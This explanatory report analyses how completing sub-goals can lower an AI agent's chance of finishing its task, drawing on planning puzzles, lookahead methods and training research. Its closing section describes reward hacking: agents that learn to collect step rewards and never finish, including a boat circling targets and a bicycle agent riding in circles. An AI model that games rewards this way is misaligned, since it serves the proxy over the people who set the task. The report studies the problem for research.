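# When progress on a sub-goal lowers an AI agent's chance of completing its task, and how to detect it

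## What it means for a step to help a sub-goal and hurt the task

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly acting and observing the result. Most current agents use a large language model to choose their actions. A developer connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, and a user describes the task in ordinary words. The model writes out an action, perhaps a search or a click. The surrounding software executes it and returns an observation, which might be a page of results or an error message. The model then chooses its next action based on everything so far, and the loop continues until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps.

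The full sequence of an agent's actions and observations is its *trajectory*, and the stored record of it is the *step log*. Trajectories have grown long. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical task grew from about 30 tool calls to more than 300 with OSWorld 2.0, a test for agents that operate a desktop computer.

An agent has to break a task of that length into pieces. The *final objective* is what the person who set the task wants to be true when the agent stops, including any limits such as a budget. A *sub-goal* is an intermediate condition that the agent pursues because meeting it should help reach the final objective. Meeting a sub-goal usually does help, but sometimes the agent does it in a way that makes the whole task less likely to succeed. Such a step is hard to spot because it looks like good work in the log.

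### A trip for $1,000

A hypothetical travel-booking agent must book a flight, a hotel and a conference pass for at most $1,000. The hotel costs $300 and the pass $150. The agent can choose between two flights. One costs $480, which brings the total to $930. The other costs $620 and is non-refundable. Booking it brings the total to $1,070, so the agent can then stay within budget only if it gets a hotel discount of at least $70.

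Each booking is a sub-goal. Staying within the budget is part of the final objective and depends on all the bookings together. The *progress score* is the share of sub-goals that count as met at a given step. It starts at 0/3, and booking either flight raises it to 1/3.

*ProCredit* (2026), a paper on training agents, defines progress in much the same way, as the fraction of executable checks that pass in the current state. A search leaves that fraction unchanged, and a wrong change can lower it by breaking a check that used to pass. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a sub-goal as complete if any step completed it, so its score never falls. If an agent cancels its only flight, it drops to 0/3 on the current-state count but stays at 1/3 on *OSWorld-Pro*'s score. The current-state count is better for finding harmful steps because it falls when the agent undoes completed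 work.

It also helps to count completed sub-goals rather than progress towards them. Wang and colleagues had people label the same trajectories independently. The labellers agreed more on whether a step completed a sub-goal (a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.940) than on whether it made progress towards one (0.869). Their example of a hard case is a step that adds both a new function and a bug to a piece of code, which a judge could reasonably count as progress or not.

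Real tests of agents include requests much like the invented one. In *COMPASS* (2025), a user wants flights and a hotel for a combined $2,200 or less. The paper notes that a "correct" tool call is only one that executes, which is necessary but not sufficient for success. Buying the $620 flight would pass that test. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) examined five-day itineraries from an agent that planned the days in sequence, and found that budget satisfaction fell from 98% on the first day to 42% on the fifth.

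Agents sometimes have more trouble with other requirements than with budgets. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, found that the strongest of 15 agents produced a fully feasible travel plan on only 46.2% of solvable tasks. Its failures were mostly in meeting the traveller's unstated needs, and it met each of the other requirements, including the budget, at least 86.7% of the time.

Agents can also make progress without succeeding on other kinds of work, so *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports sub-goal completion and task success rates separately. Hu and colleagues cite leaderboard figures for OSWorld 2.0 on which the best agents earn 77.7% in partial credit and complete 44.3% of tasks in full. An agent that does nine parts of a job well and then fails the tenth produces the same gap, so the gap does not prove that completing sub-goals did any harm.

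### Success probability and advantage

Since the progress score rates the two flights alike, telling them apart takes a second quantity. Suppose the agent goes on to complete the task 90% of the time after buying the cheap flight and 20% of the time after buying the dear one, and suppose it picks the cheap one 70% of the time. The *success probability*, V for short, is the chance that this agent, continuing from this point, reaches the final objective. Just before the purchase it is

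V = 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.69.

The *value of an action*, usually Q, is the same chance once the agent has settled on that action: 0.90 for the cheap flight and 0.20 for the dear one. V is the average of these values, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus that average:

A = Q − V.

The cheap flight has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.69 = +0.21, and the expensive one has an advantage of 0.20 − 0.69 = −0.49. The advantages at any one point average to zero when weighted by how often the agent picks each action (here, 0.7 × 0.21 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0). So an advantage compares an action with what this agent tends to do in the same situation.

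These quantities come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language-model agents and, like this report, treats V and Q as chances of eventual success. A single log does not contain V, because V depends on possible continuations, most of which never happened. One can estimate V by running the agent many times from the same point. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) used five independent continuations from chosen points in failed runs.

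*Rewarding Progress* (2024) subtracts V from Q because Q, the chance of success after the action, mixes the merit of the action with the merit of the state in which the agent took it. An agent that has already bought the $620 flight and then finds a promising discount page might raise its chances from 0.20 to 0.35. An agent with the $480 flight that wastes money on an upgrade might cut its chances from 0.90 to 0.60. The upgrade has the higher Q, 0.60 against 0.35, even though its advantage is −0.30 and that of finding the discount page is +0.15.

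A *reversal* is a step that raises the progress score but has a negative advantage for the final objective. Buying the $620 flight is a reversal because it raises progress from 0/3 to 1/3 and has an advantage of −0.49.

A run can succeed despite a reversal or fail without one. Over many runs, the travel agent fails 31% of the time. Runs with the expensive flight account for 24 of those 31 percentage points, and runs with the cheap flight account for the other 7. The agent bought the cheap flight in about 23% of failures, so blaming the flight for every failure would sometimes be wrong. It bought the expensive flight in about 9% of successes, where a discount made up for the higher fare, so a search for reversals that covers only failed runs will miss some.

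### Bad news

It is tempting to simplify all this and look for the step at which V dropped. That goes wrong whenever a step brings information.

Suppose the agent has bought the $480 flight, so V is 0.90, and now looks up the hotel. The $300 price came from a listing that may be out of date. Nine times in ten the price still holds, and the agent then succeeds 98% of the time. One time in ten the hotel has gone up to $450, which brings the trip to $1,080, and the agent succeeds only 18% of the time, by finding a way to save $80. The average is still 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90. If the search returns $450, V falls from 0.90 to 0.18, a larger drop than the $620 flight caused, but the search did no harm because the hotel would have cost $450 whether or not the agent looked.

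The advantage is correct here because it averages over everything the search might have returned. If the agent always searches at this point, the value of the search and V are both 0.90, so the advantage is zero.

Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give the general form of this argument. They begin with two people who each pick lottery numbers. One wins, but both picks had the same expected payoff, so the winner owes the prize to luck. They then treat the randomness of the world as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature, and show that the outcome of any run splits exactly into the expected outcome at the start, the advantages of the agent's actions, and the corresponding effects of nature's moves. With success as 1, failure as 0 and no discounting of later rewards, three runs of the travel agent look like this (assume that its later choices make no difference):

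- It buys the $620 flight and no discount appears: 0.69 − 0.49 − 0.20 = 0.
- It buys the $620 flight and a discount appears: 0.69 − 0.49 + 0.80 = 1.
- It buys the $480 flight, the hotel turns out to cost $450, and no saving appears: 0.69 + 0.21 − 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.

When a run fails after the agent chooses the $620 flight, the failure is due to both a bad choice and some ordinary bad luck. The $480 flight was a good choice, so failures after it are due to bad luck alone.

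The distinction is easy to overlook in practice. Xi and colleagues compute an advantage by subtracting the value of the previous action from the value of the current one, which works because actions in their setting have fixed, predictable results. On a live booking site, the same subtraction would attribute the 0.72 drop in value caused by the hotel's new price to whatever the agent did next. Choudhury (2025) stresses in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* that agents generally work in environments where the effects of an action are uncertain, so the problem is common.

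A log can help explain a drop in V by showing what kind of action the agent took. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates what an agent knows from what its actions have changed in the outside world. A query changes only what the agent knows, so when V drops after a step that only read something, the most likely explanation is that the agent learned bad news. But reading can itself lower V, because even a harmless search uses up a step and a very long page can push the budget out of the model's context window. A purchase can also reveal bad news. If a $90 charge is added to the $480 flight at payment, the trip costs $1,020, and whether the agent erred depends on whether it could have seen the charge beforehand.

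V also depends on what counts as the "point" in "continuing from this point." Choudhury defines the state as the history of observations and actions, which is roughly the information the agent has. Hu and colleagues define it as the full condition of the machine, including its hidden parts. If a saved state includes the booking site's database, with the hotel already at $450, then V is low both before and after the search, and the sudden drop disappears. Both definitions are legitimate. The history-based one is suited to judging whether the agent chose sensibly, while the full-state one shows which outcomes were still possible.

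### Detours, ordinary mistakes and dead ends

A *detour* is the opposite of a reversal: it raises the success probability but brings no visible sub-goal progress, or undoes some. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that wants to post a comment and must first leave the page to log in. In the travel example, the agent might sort the fares by price before buying. If this raises its chance of picking the cheap flight from 70% to 90%, the success probability rises from 0.69 to 0.83, even though nothing is booked yet.

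Cancelling a booking can be a detour too. If the airline would refund the $620 flight for a fee of $50, cancelling would take the progress score back to 0/3 but make the cheap plan possible again, at $980 including the fee. If the fee were $100, the cheap plan would cost $1,030, and cancelling would gain nothing.

An *ordinary mistake* lowers the chance of success and completes no sub-goal. Before booking anything, the agent might buy $90 of non-refundable insurance that nobody asked for, which pushes even the cheap trip to $1,020. This may do as much harm as a reversal, but a reader of the log is more likely to notice it, because no completed sub-goal offsets the expense. Many mistakes hardly matter. An agent that clicks the wrong button can often press "back", as Xi and colleagues note, so the click's advantage is close to zero.

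A *dead end* is a state from which no continuation reaches the final objective. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) defines it strictly for hospital care, as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever treatment the patient receives next. The $620 flight does not create a dead end, because a discount may still turn up. But if the agent then pays the full $300 for a non-refundable room, it has only $80 left for a $150 pass. Unless someone sells the pass for $80 or less, the agent can no longer complete the task, even though booking the room raised its progress score to 2/3.

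The table compares these steps under two assumptions. The agent sorts fares or buys insurance so rarely that V before the flight stays at 0.69, and its chance of success after buying the insurance is 25%.

| Step | Progress score | V before | Value of the action | Advantage | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the $480 flight | 0/3 → 1/3 | 0.69 | 0.90 | +0.21 | Useful progress |
| Buy the $620 flight | 0/3 → 1/3 | 0.69 | 0.20 | −0.49 | Reversal |
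| Sort the fares by price | 0/3 → 0/3 | 0.69 | 0.83 | +0.14 | Detour |
| Buy $90 of insurance | 0/3 → 0/3 | 0.69 | 0.25 | −0.44 | Ordinary mistake |
| Look up the hotel after the $480 flight | 1/3 → 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Harmless, even if the news is bad |
| Pay $300 for the room after the $620 flight | 1/3 → 2/3 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | Reversal into a dead end |

Paying for the hotel room makes the task impossible, but its advantage is less negative than the expensive flight's because most of the chance of success was already gone. An investigator who looks only for the moment when the task became impossible will pick the hotel booking and miss the larger loss at the flight. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes the related point that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later.

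### Whose chance of success?

V depends on both the situation and the agent. Suppose a conference rate that would rescue the $620 trip exists 60% of the time, and the travel agent finds it in only a third of those cases, which gives it a 20% chance of success. A more thorough agent that always asks the hotel would succeed 60% of the time from the same position. If it also succeeds 95% of the time after the cheap flight, and chooses between the flights as the first agent does, its V before the purchase is 0.845. The expensive flight then has an advantage of about −0.25, so buying it lowers this agent's chance of success by about half as much as it lowers the first agent's.

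Hu and colleagues measured this kind of difference. They took runs in which an agent had failed, restored the state at a chosen distance after the error, and let an agent continue without telling it that anything was wrong. They compared Kimi-K3, a commercial model, with a model they had trained on examples of recovery, starting both from states in Kimi-K3's failed runs. Resuming directly after the error, Kimi-K3 completed 11.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, and the trained model completed 16.6%. Resuming twenty steps after the error, Kimi-K3 did better, completing 23.1% to the trained model's 15.2%. Success in any of three attempts is a more generous measure than V, and the later figures rest on fewer cases. Still, the chances of success from a damaged state depend on the agent, and which of two agents does better can change with the state.

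So whoever estimates V should use the agent under investigation. Using a stronger agent hides harm, because almost every step looks fine when the agent can recover from almost any mistake. *Rewarding Progress* reports a version of this problem, in which values from a strong second model can give unmerited credit to trivial actions.

The definition of a reversal can miss a harmful step if the agent always takes it. Suppose an agent always buys the $620 flight. Its V before the purchase is 0.20 and the value of the purchase is also 0.20, so the advantage is zero. The purchase therefore doesn't count as a reversal, although it loses most of the agent's chance of completing the task on every run. The remedy is to compare the step with the best available alternative as well as with the agent's average. Buying the cheap flight and then acting as the original agent usually does would have given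 a value of 0.90, which is 0.70 higher.

The limit of that comparison is the *best achievable chance*, the probability of success under the best possible continuation. After the $620 flight it is 0.60, because no agent can succeed when there is no discount to find. The original agent's V is 0.20, so a better agent could recover up to 0.40, but no agent can recover the 0.40 between 0.60 and 1. Hu and colleagues base their notion of a root cause on what remained solvable, so it depends on the best achievable chance rather than on one agent's odds.

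A dead end is a state where the ceiling is zero, and repeated failure by one agent does not prove that. Hu and colleagues also restored states from the failures of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the base model for their recovery training. Five steps after the error, the untrained model solved none of the tasks in three attempts each. The trained version solved 3.5% of them from the same states, so at least some of those states were not dead ends. When the agent has $80 left and needs a $150 pass, subtraction is enough to check for a dead end without a re-run, provided the log records the prices and the refund rules.

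## How completing a sub-goal can block the rest of the task

AI researchers ran into harmful sub-goals decades before language-model agents existed. In *classical planning*, a program receives a complete description of a small world, a list of possible actions and a set of conditions to bring about. It must work out a sequence of actions before carrying any of them out. Each action has one predictable result, so bad luck can't explain why early planners had trouble with problems involving only three blocks.

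### The three-block puzzle

The *Sussman anomaly* is a planning puzzle named after Gerald Sussman, who described it in his doctoral research. Block C sits on block A, and block B is next to them on the table. The planner can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. It has to build a tower with A on B and B on C, so its two sub-goals are "A on B" and "B on C".

Suppose the planner works on "A on B" first. C is in the way, so the planner moves C to the table and then puts A on B. That completes the sub-goal, but now the planner can't move B onto C until it takes A off again.

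Now suppose the planner works on "B on C" first. Nothing sits on B or C, so one move completes the sub-goal. But A is then at the bottom of a pile of three. To free A, the planner has to take B off C, which undoes the sub-goal it just completed.

Both routes take five moves, but the best plan takes three: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. A planner that considers only one sub-goal at a time will miss this plan, because putting B on C doesn't require moving C to the table, and putting A on B doesn't require moving B.

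Here, completing a sub-goal too early adds two moves but does no lasting harm. With a limit of four moves, though, it would make the task impossible to complete.

### Finding a safe order

Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, called sub-goals *serializable* if a planner can meet them one at a time, in some order, without ever having to undo an earlier one.

The planner can complete the right sub-goal first, "B on C", and still get stuck if it moves B while C is still on A. It has to put C on the table beforehand. Similarly, either flight completes the travel agent's flight booking, but only one leaves enough money. Korf pointed out that adding a sub-goal to put the bottom block on the table removes the problem, because a planner can then build the tower from the bottom up without undoing anything. He concluded that the conflict came from the choice of sub-goals and not from the blocks. Likewise,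 if an AI agent's list of sub-goals leaves out a condition that the others depend on, a harmful step can look like progress.

The lecture slide *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* defines a stronger property, *trivial serializability*, which requires that every plan the planner might make for one sub-goal extends to a plan for both. *A Candidate Set Based Analysis of Subgoal Interactions* (1996) similarly explains conflicts in terms of which complete plans remain possible given a partial plan for each sub-goal.

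For some problems, no convenient list of sub-goals works. Getting the last pieces of a Rubik's Cube into place, for example, means moving pieces that were already right. For the smaller 2×2×2 cube, Korf computed the length of the shortest solution from each of the 3,674,160 positions and compared it with four simple measures of progress, such as the number of pieces in the right place. The average position is 8.76 moves from the solution. Positions with low scores and positions with high scores were about equally far away, generally within 10% of that average, and the positions that scored closest to a solved cube were further away than average. Such a score would be useless for choosing the next move. Korf's program solved the cube with *macro-operators*, sequences of moves that disturb finished pieces and restore them by the end.

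Later researchers asked how a planner could find a safe order without solving the whole problem first. In *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, Koehler and Hoffmann (2000) call an ordering *forced* if completing X first makes Y impossible, so that Y has to come before X or at the same time. They call it *reasonable* to put Y first if the planner could still reach Y after X but would waste moves by having to undo X on the way.

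They proved that deciding whether either ordering holds is, in general, at least as hard as planning. So there is no quick general check that a sub-goal is safe to complete. But a faster test finds many of the conflicts. It lists the facts that can never be true while X holds, then checks whether every action that could bring about Y needs one of those facts. For example, suppose X is "A on B" and Y is "B on C". A robot arm has to hold B to put it on C, and it can't hold B while A is on top. So Y should come before X.

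In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner split standard planning problems into 37,921 problems with a single goal each. A simple search that ignored the goal until it reached it solved 34,627 of them, which suggests that the original problems were difficult because they combined goals. They then built a planner that meets one goal at a time and checks whether it would later have to undo the goals it has already met. It solved 21 problems in one set of 22, while a more conventional planner solved 11. However, the check does not rule out dead ends.

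### Four ways a completed sub-goal does harm

An agent that uses tools faces similar conflicts in an environment it can only partly observe. Completing a sub-goal can harm the rest of its task in at least four ways.

Completing one sub-goal can undo a condition that another needs, as in the blocks puzzle. Suppose an agent has to get a payroll program and a reporting program running on the same server. The payroll program needs version 2 of a shared library, so the agent upgrades the library and payroll starts. The reporting program runs only with version 1. If the agent goes back to version 1, reporting starts and payroll breaks. Giving each program its own copy of the library would have avoided the conflict. The agent can still repair the damage if it notices, but it probably won't notice if it tests each program once and never returns to it.

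The step can also use up something the sub-goals share, such as money, tool calls, time or context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). Suppose an agent has 100 tool calls to research three companies, and each company needs at least 25. If it spends 55 calls on an excellent profile of one company, it has 45 left but needs at least 50 for the other two. The agent has not undone any finished work, and researching the companies in a different order would not have helped. The budget failures that Bui and colleagues found late in five-day itineraries fit this pattern.

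*DeepPlanning* (2026) argues that earlier tests of tool use mostly measured how well agents follow complex instructions, and did not properly test whether they can backtrack when a shared resource limits the whole plan. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the model Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on only 11.8% of the tasks in TravelPlanner, a test that combines many tools and constraints, but we can't tell from that overall success rate how many of the failures came from overspending.

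An irreversible step can close off options. Suppose an agent has to move a company's files to a new disk and wipe the old one. If it wipes the old disk before checking the copy, it completes a sub-goal but fails the whole task if the copy is incomplete. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores where some plausible actions lead to dead ends. They recorded the first such action in each run and found that agents that chose step by step made this error earlier than agents that looked ahead. In the travel example, booking the $620 flight overspends and also closes off options, because the flight has no refund.

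Lastly, a step can pass a sub-goal check with a faulty result that later steps trust. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) has an option that creates this situation by replacing some of the tools an agent can find with broken ones. Some of these return an error message, and others return a wrong value without warning, for example when the agent looks up the status of a refund. Every altered task still has a working route to the answer. An agent that gets an error message knows it has to try something else, but one that gets a wrong refund status has good reason to mark the sub-goal complete and continue. Calling the tool may have been sensible, and the agent's mistake, if it made one, was relying on the value without checking it.

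*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes broken tools among its 4,209 test cases, which cover 22 domains. The 12 models tested had systematic weaknesses in coping with unreliable tools and in planning over many steps.

Researchers build tests like these to provoke failures, so the results provide little evidence of how often each mechanism causes problems in ordinary use. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, concludes that an agent can be competent at sub-tasks without being reliable on whole tasks. This can happen even when completing one sub-goal doesn't interfere with the others. For example, an agent that completes each of 20 independent sub-goals 95% of the time will complete all 20 only about 36% of the time.

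### Tempting first steps

Experiments that compare an agent's choice with its alternatives give better evidence about harmful choices. Wang and colleagues ran such experiments on *myopic traps*, their term for first actions that score well at the time but lead to a much worse outcome than an alternative would. Not every trap is a reversal, because a trap need not complete a sub-goal, but an agent is drawn to both because they look good at the time.

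The agents had to answer questions using a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links such as "directed by" connect people, places and things. For example, to find out where a film's director went to university, an agent could follow a link from the film to the director and then another to the university. A link to the filming location might look relevant to a "where" question but would lead away from the answer. The questions came from three data sets: WebQSP, whose questions mostly require one or two links; CWQ, whose questions typically require two to four; and GrailQA, which tests more complex combinations. For each question, the agent worked in a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer.

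Wang and colleagues identified the traps without running any agent. They listed every possible first action and gave each a local score for how good it looked at that moment. They then used the graph to check whether the answer was still reachable after that action and, if so, how long the shortest path to it was. An action was a trap if it had one of the highest local scores but left the answer unreachable, or much further away, compared with some other action. Every question also had to include at least one non-trap action that left the answer reachable.

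They compared four ways of choosing an action. Step-by-step choice takes the action with the highest local score. Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores. Shallow lookahead simulates each action together with the step after it. FLARE, which Wang and colleagues propose, simulates many paths and judges each one as a whole. The table gives their results across the three data sets.

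| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Shallow lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Looking one step further ahead cut the share of traps by more than half. Beam search, which considers more paths without looking ahead, increased it, because beam search ranks paths by the sum of their local scores and traps have high local scores. Yet agents using beam search answered more questions correctly than agents using step-by-step choice on all three data sets (63.3% against 59.8% on CWQ, averaged over models and agent designs). They also recovered from errors about twice as often, so the trap rate alone doesn't determine how often an agent succeeds.

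The table does not mean that an agent choosing step by step falls into a trap on half of all questions. On GrailQA, such an agent fell into a trap 58.7% of the time and recovered from its first error 4.8% of the time. If both rates applied to every question, it could have answered at most 44% correctly, but it answered at least 71.7% correctly with every model. The trap rates may cover only questions that had a trap to choose, or the models may sometimes have left the right path and still answered correctly from memory.

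Wang and colleagues also chose the first action for every method. The methods performed equally well when that action was correct, and all failed when it was a trap. The equal performance after a correct start is good evidence that the methods differed mainly in their first choice. The failures are less informative, because some traps make the answer unreachable by definition.

In a review of 50 failed runs for each method and data set, most failures of step-by-step choice and beam search began with a tempting early action. With FLARE, the agent more often got stuck in loops or stopped too soon.

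These experiments leave out much of what makes an agent's work difficult. The agents knew what each action would do, a path to the answer always existed, and most questions needed only a few links. The models, all from 2024, were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

### A proof about the worst case

Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent that chooses each action by a local score can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose the score ranks action *a* above action *b*. One can then construct an environment where *a* leads to no reward, while *b* leads to a reward of M one step later. The agent takes *a* and ends with 0, missing a reward that can be made as large as one likes.

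Beam search fails in a similar world. Suppose it keeps the B highest-scoring paths, and the world has B + 1 worthless actions that score 1 each and one good action that scores 0. The worthless actions fill the beam, so the agent discards the good action before seeing what it leads to. Looking one step past the first action solves both problems, because the agent can then see the reward.

The proof shows that a bad world exists for any such score, but not how often an agent will meet one. Whether the score is sensible to use depends on that frequency. Similarly, choosing restaurants by their menus can lead to an arbitrarily bad meal, but may still be sensible if menus rarely mislead.

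The trouble also comes from the score, not from choosing one step at a time. An agent that always took the action that left it with the best achievable chance of success would also choose one step at a time, but it would never enter a trap. The proof works because the local score is not required to account for later consequences.

### Do language models choose greedily?

Wang and colleagues treat a language model's step-by-step reasoning as a form of greedy choice, and in their experiments the step-by-step method is defined as taking whichever action scores best right now. But a model that reasons before it acts can write that a flight leaves $380 when the hotel and pass cost $450, and then choose a different flight. So the 55.6% figure measures a rule for choosing actions, and a model that thinks through the consequences might do much better.

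But a model can write about the consequences without using them to decide what to do. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examined language models playing four-in-a-row. Their written reasoning looked like a search through possible moves and replies, but they chose their moves by a short-sighted mechanism. Human experts, by contrast, played better because they looked further ahead. This supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion, though the evidence comes from only one board game.

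Results on classical planning problems suggest the opposite. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa (2025) tested models on new problems based on a recent International Planning Competition and checked their plans with a validation program. GPT-3.5 solved none, whereas GPT-5 did about as well as the classical planners. Performance fell when the problems used meaningless names, so that models could not rely on everyday knowledge, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still rivalled the best planners. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 blocks-world problems in a set chosen for complexity, while two classical planners with a five-minute limit solved 22 and 13.

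These results are evidence against the idea that language models can only choose greedily. However, the models in these tests received a complete description of the problem and only had to produce a plan, which they could revise before any action was taken. An agent often learns a price or a rule only by acting, and some of its actions can't be undone, so a model that can plan a solution to the three-block puzzle might still buy the wrong flight.

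### Looking ahead

FLARE is designed to prevent harmful early steps by having the agent examine the consequences of its options before it acts. In the knowledge-graph experiments, a language model proposed up to eight actions from the current state. The program then simulated 16 continuations, each up to three steps long, and favoured actions that had done well so far or that it had rarely tried. A language model compared the resulting paths and scored each one as a whole. Each action received the average score of the paths that passed through it, and the agent took the action with the highest average. It then repeated the process from the new state.

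This helped small models a lot. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o choosing step by step in five of six comparisons, and trailed by 0.1 percentage points in the sixth. The simulations take extra computation, about 21,000 tokens (small chunks of text that a model processes) per question in one set of runs.

Lookahead only helps if it reaches far enough. Wang and colleagues prove that in a task of H steps, an agent that counts only the next k rewards can, in the worst case, fall short of the best result by at least

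R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R is the largest possible reward for one step and the brackets mean rounding down. With 31 steps and a lookahead of two, that comes to ten such rewards. Even in the travel example, looking ahead by one booking would miss the problem, since the $620 flight and the hotel together cost $920. Only the conference pass takes the total over $1,000.

The agent also needs a way to simulate its actions. In a knowledge graph, it can look up where a link leads. On a live booking site, it can't undo a ticket purchase, so it has to predict the result before buying. If it forgets about the conference pass when choosing a flight, it may also forget about the pass when predicting the result. FLARE replans after every action, which lets the agent change its later steps but not reverse a purchase it has already made.

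Training can also give an agent some of this foresight. On 200 ALFWorld chores, an agent that alternated between reasoning and acting completed 61.3%, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting completed 77.4% without FLARE, a difference of less than one chore in 200.

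## When training rewards the sub-goal

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to plan ahead, but it can also teach it to pursue sub-goals at the expense of the task. During training, the agent attempts many tasks, and a program adjusts the model to make highly rewarded actions more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. For example, the travel agent might receive 1 for a complete trip within $1,000 and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* is given for individual steps, such as booking a flight. An agent can block its own task through poor planning alone, but a badly chosen process reward also encourages this.

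### Why developers reward individual steps

Many developers train agents with *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and training compares each run's reward with the group's average. It then makes actions from above-average runs more likely and those from below-average runs less likely. When the reward depends only on the final outcome, every step in a run gets the same credit.

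This works on average, because the expected credit for buying the $620 flight equals the purchase's advantage, −0.49, before GRPO rescales the numbers. But one in five trips with that flight succeeds because of a discount, and training then reinforces the purchase along with everything else the agent did. It takes many runs for these lucky successes to average out.

Hard tasks cause another problem. If every run in a group fails, no run is better than average, and the agent learns nothing from the task. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the chance that a group of n runs contains both a success and a failure when each run succeeds with probability p:

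1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent completes a task 5% of the time, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 34% with 8 runs and 81% with 32. When only one run in eight succeeds, GRPO scores it at about +2.65 and each failure at about −0.38, so that one lucky run can dominate what the agent learns.

A process reward can help with both problems. It can rank runs that all failed, and it can separate good steps from bad ones within a run.

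### Learning not to finish

An agent rewarded for booking a flight gets the same reward for either flight. If the $620 flight is at the top of the page, buying it is the quickest way to get the reward.

The agent may even receive more reward by never finishing. Suppose completing the trip gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, each approved step gives 0.1, and a run can last 100 steps. An agent that finishes at step 20 gets at most 3, while one that keeps taking approved steps until the run reaches its limit gets 10.

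In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study this problem in a world with three states. The agent starts in a *common state*, where its reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance, ε, of reaching an *intermediate state*, where its reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the *goal*, where its reward is M. From the goal, it returns to the common state.

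Let M be 20 and ε be 1/50. A full round takes 52 steps on average: 50 in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. An agent that keeps finishing earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or 19/52 ≈ 0.37 per step. No policy does better, and the worst policy is to stay in the intermediate state, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose a developer changes the reward in the intermediate state from −1 to 1 per step to encourage the agent to reach it. Under the new reward, finishing the task earns an average of 21/52, or about 0.40, per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. An agent that maximizes this reward will go to the intermediate state and never leave, which earns −1 per step under the original reward. The reward for reaching the goal is still 20 times the reward for a step in the intermediate state, but the agent can collect it only once every 52 steps.

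The result depends on how long the agent takes to return to the intermediate state. If it spends an average of n steps in the common state, it prefers to stay in the intermediate state when the reward there exceeds M/(n + 1). With M = 20 and n = 50, that threshold is 20/51, or about 0.39. In Marklund and colleagues' figure illustrating their example, M is also 20 but ε is 1/15, so the threshold is 20/16, or 1.25. A reward of 1 would not trap the agent there, because finishing would earn 21/17, or about 1.24, per step. They also describe a reward of M/20 at the intermediate state, which traps the agent only if ε is below 1/19.

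Their theorem covers rewards that confuse how good a state is in itself with how promising it is. Let r be the true reward of a state. Let V* be its long-run value under the best policy, meaning how much more reward than usual the agent can expect from there on. A substitute reward r̂ *conflates* the two to degree β if, apart from rescaling and adding a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*,

where β is above 0 and at most 1. The theorem states that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough M and a small enough ε guarantee that an agent maximizing r̂ earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

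The proof assumes that ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². For 10% conflation, the chance of leaving must be below 1 in 30 and the goal must be worth more than 900. But the failure can occur well outside these limits. With M = 20, a little over 7% conflation is enough to cause it when ε is 1 in 50, and about 13% is enough when ε is 1 in 15.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make this failure likely:

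- Some states bring a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but they bring a reward well below average.

Language-model agents usually meet the first condition, since finishing a task ends the run. Meeting the second depends on whether the process reward is given for something they can keep doing. The theorem applies only to the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work.

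They do describe similar failures in more complicated settings. A boat-racing agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course, and learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without completing a lap. An agent steering a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its destination, and learned to ride in circles instead of arriving. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

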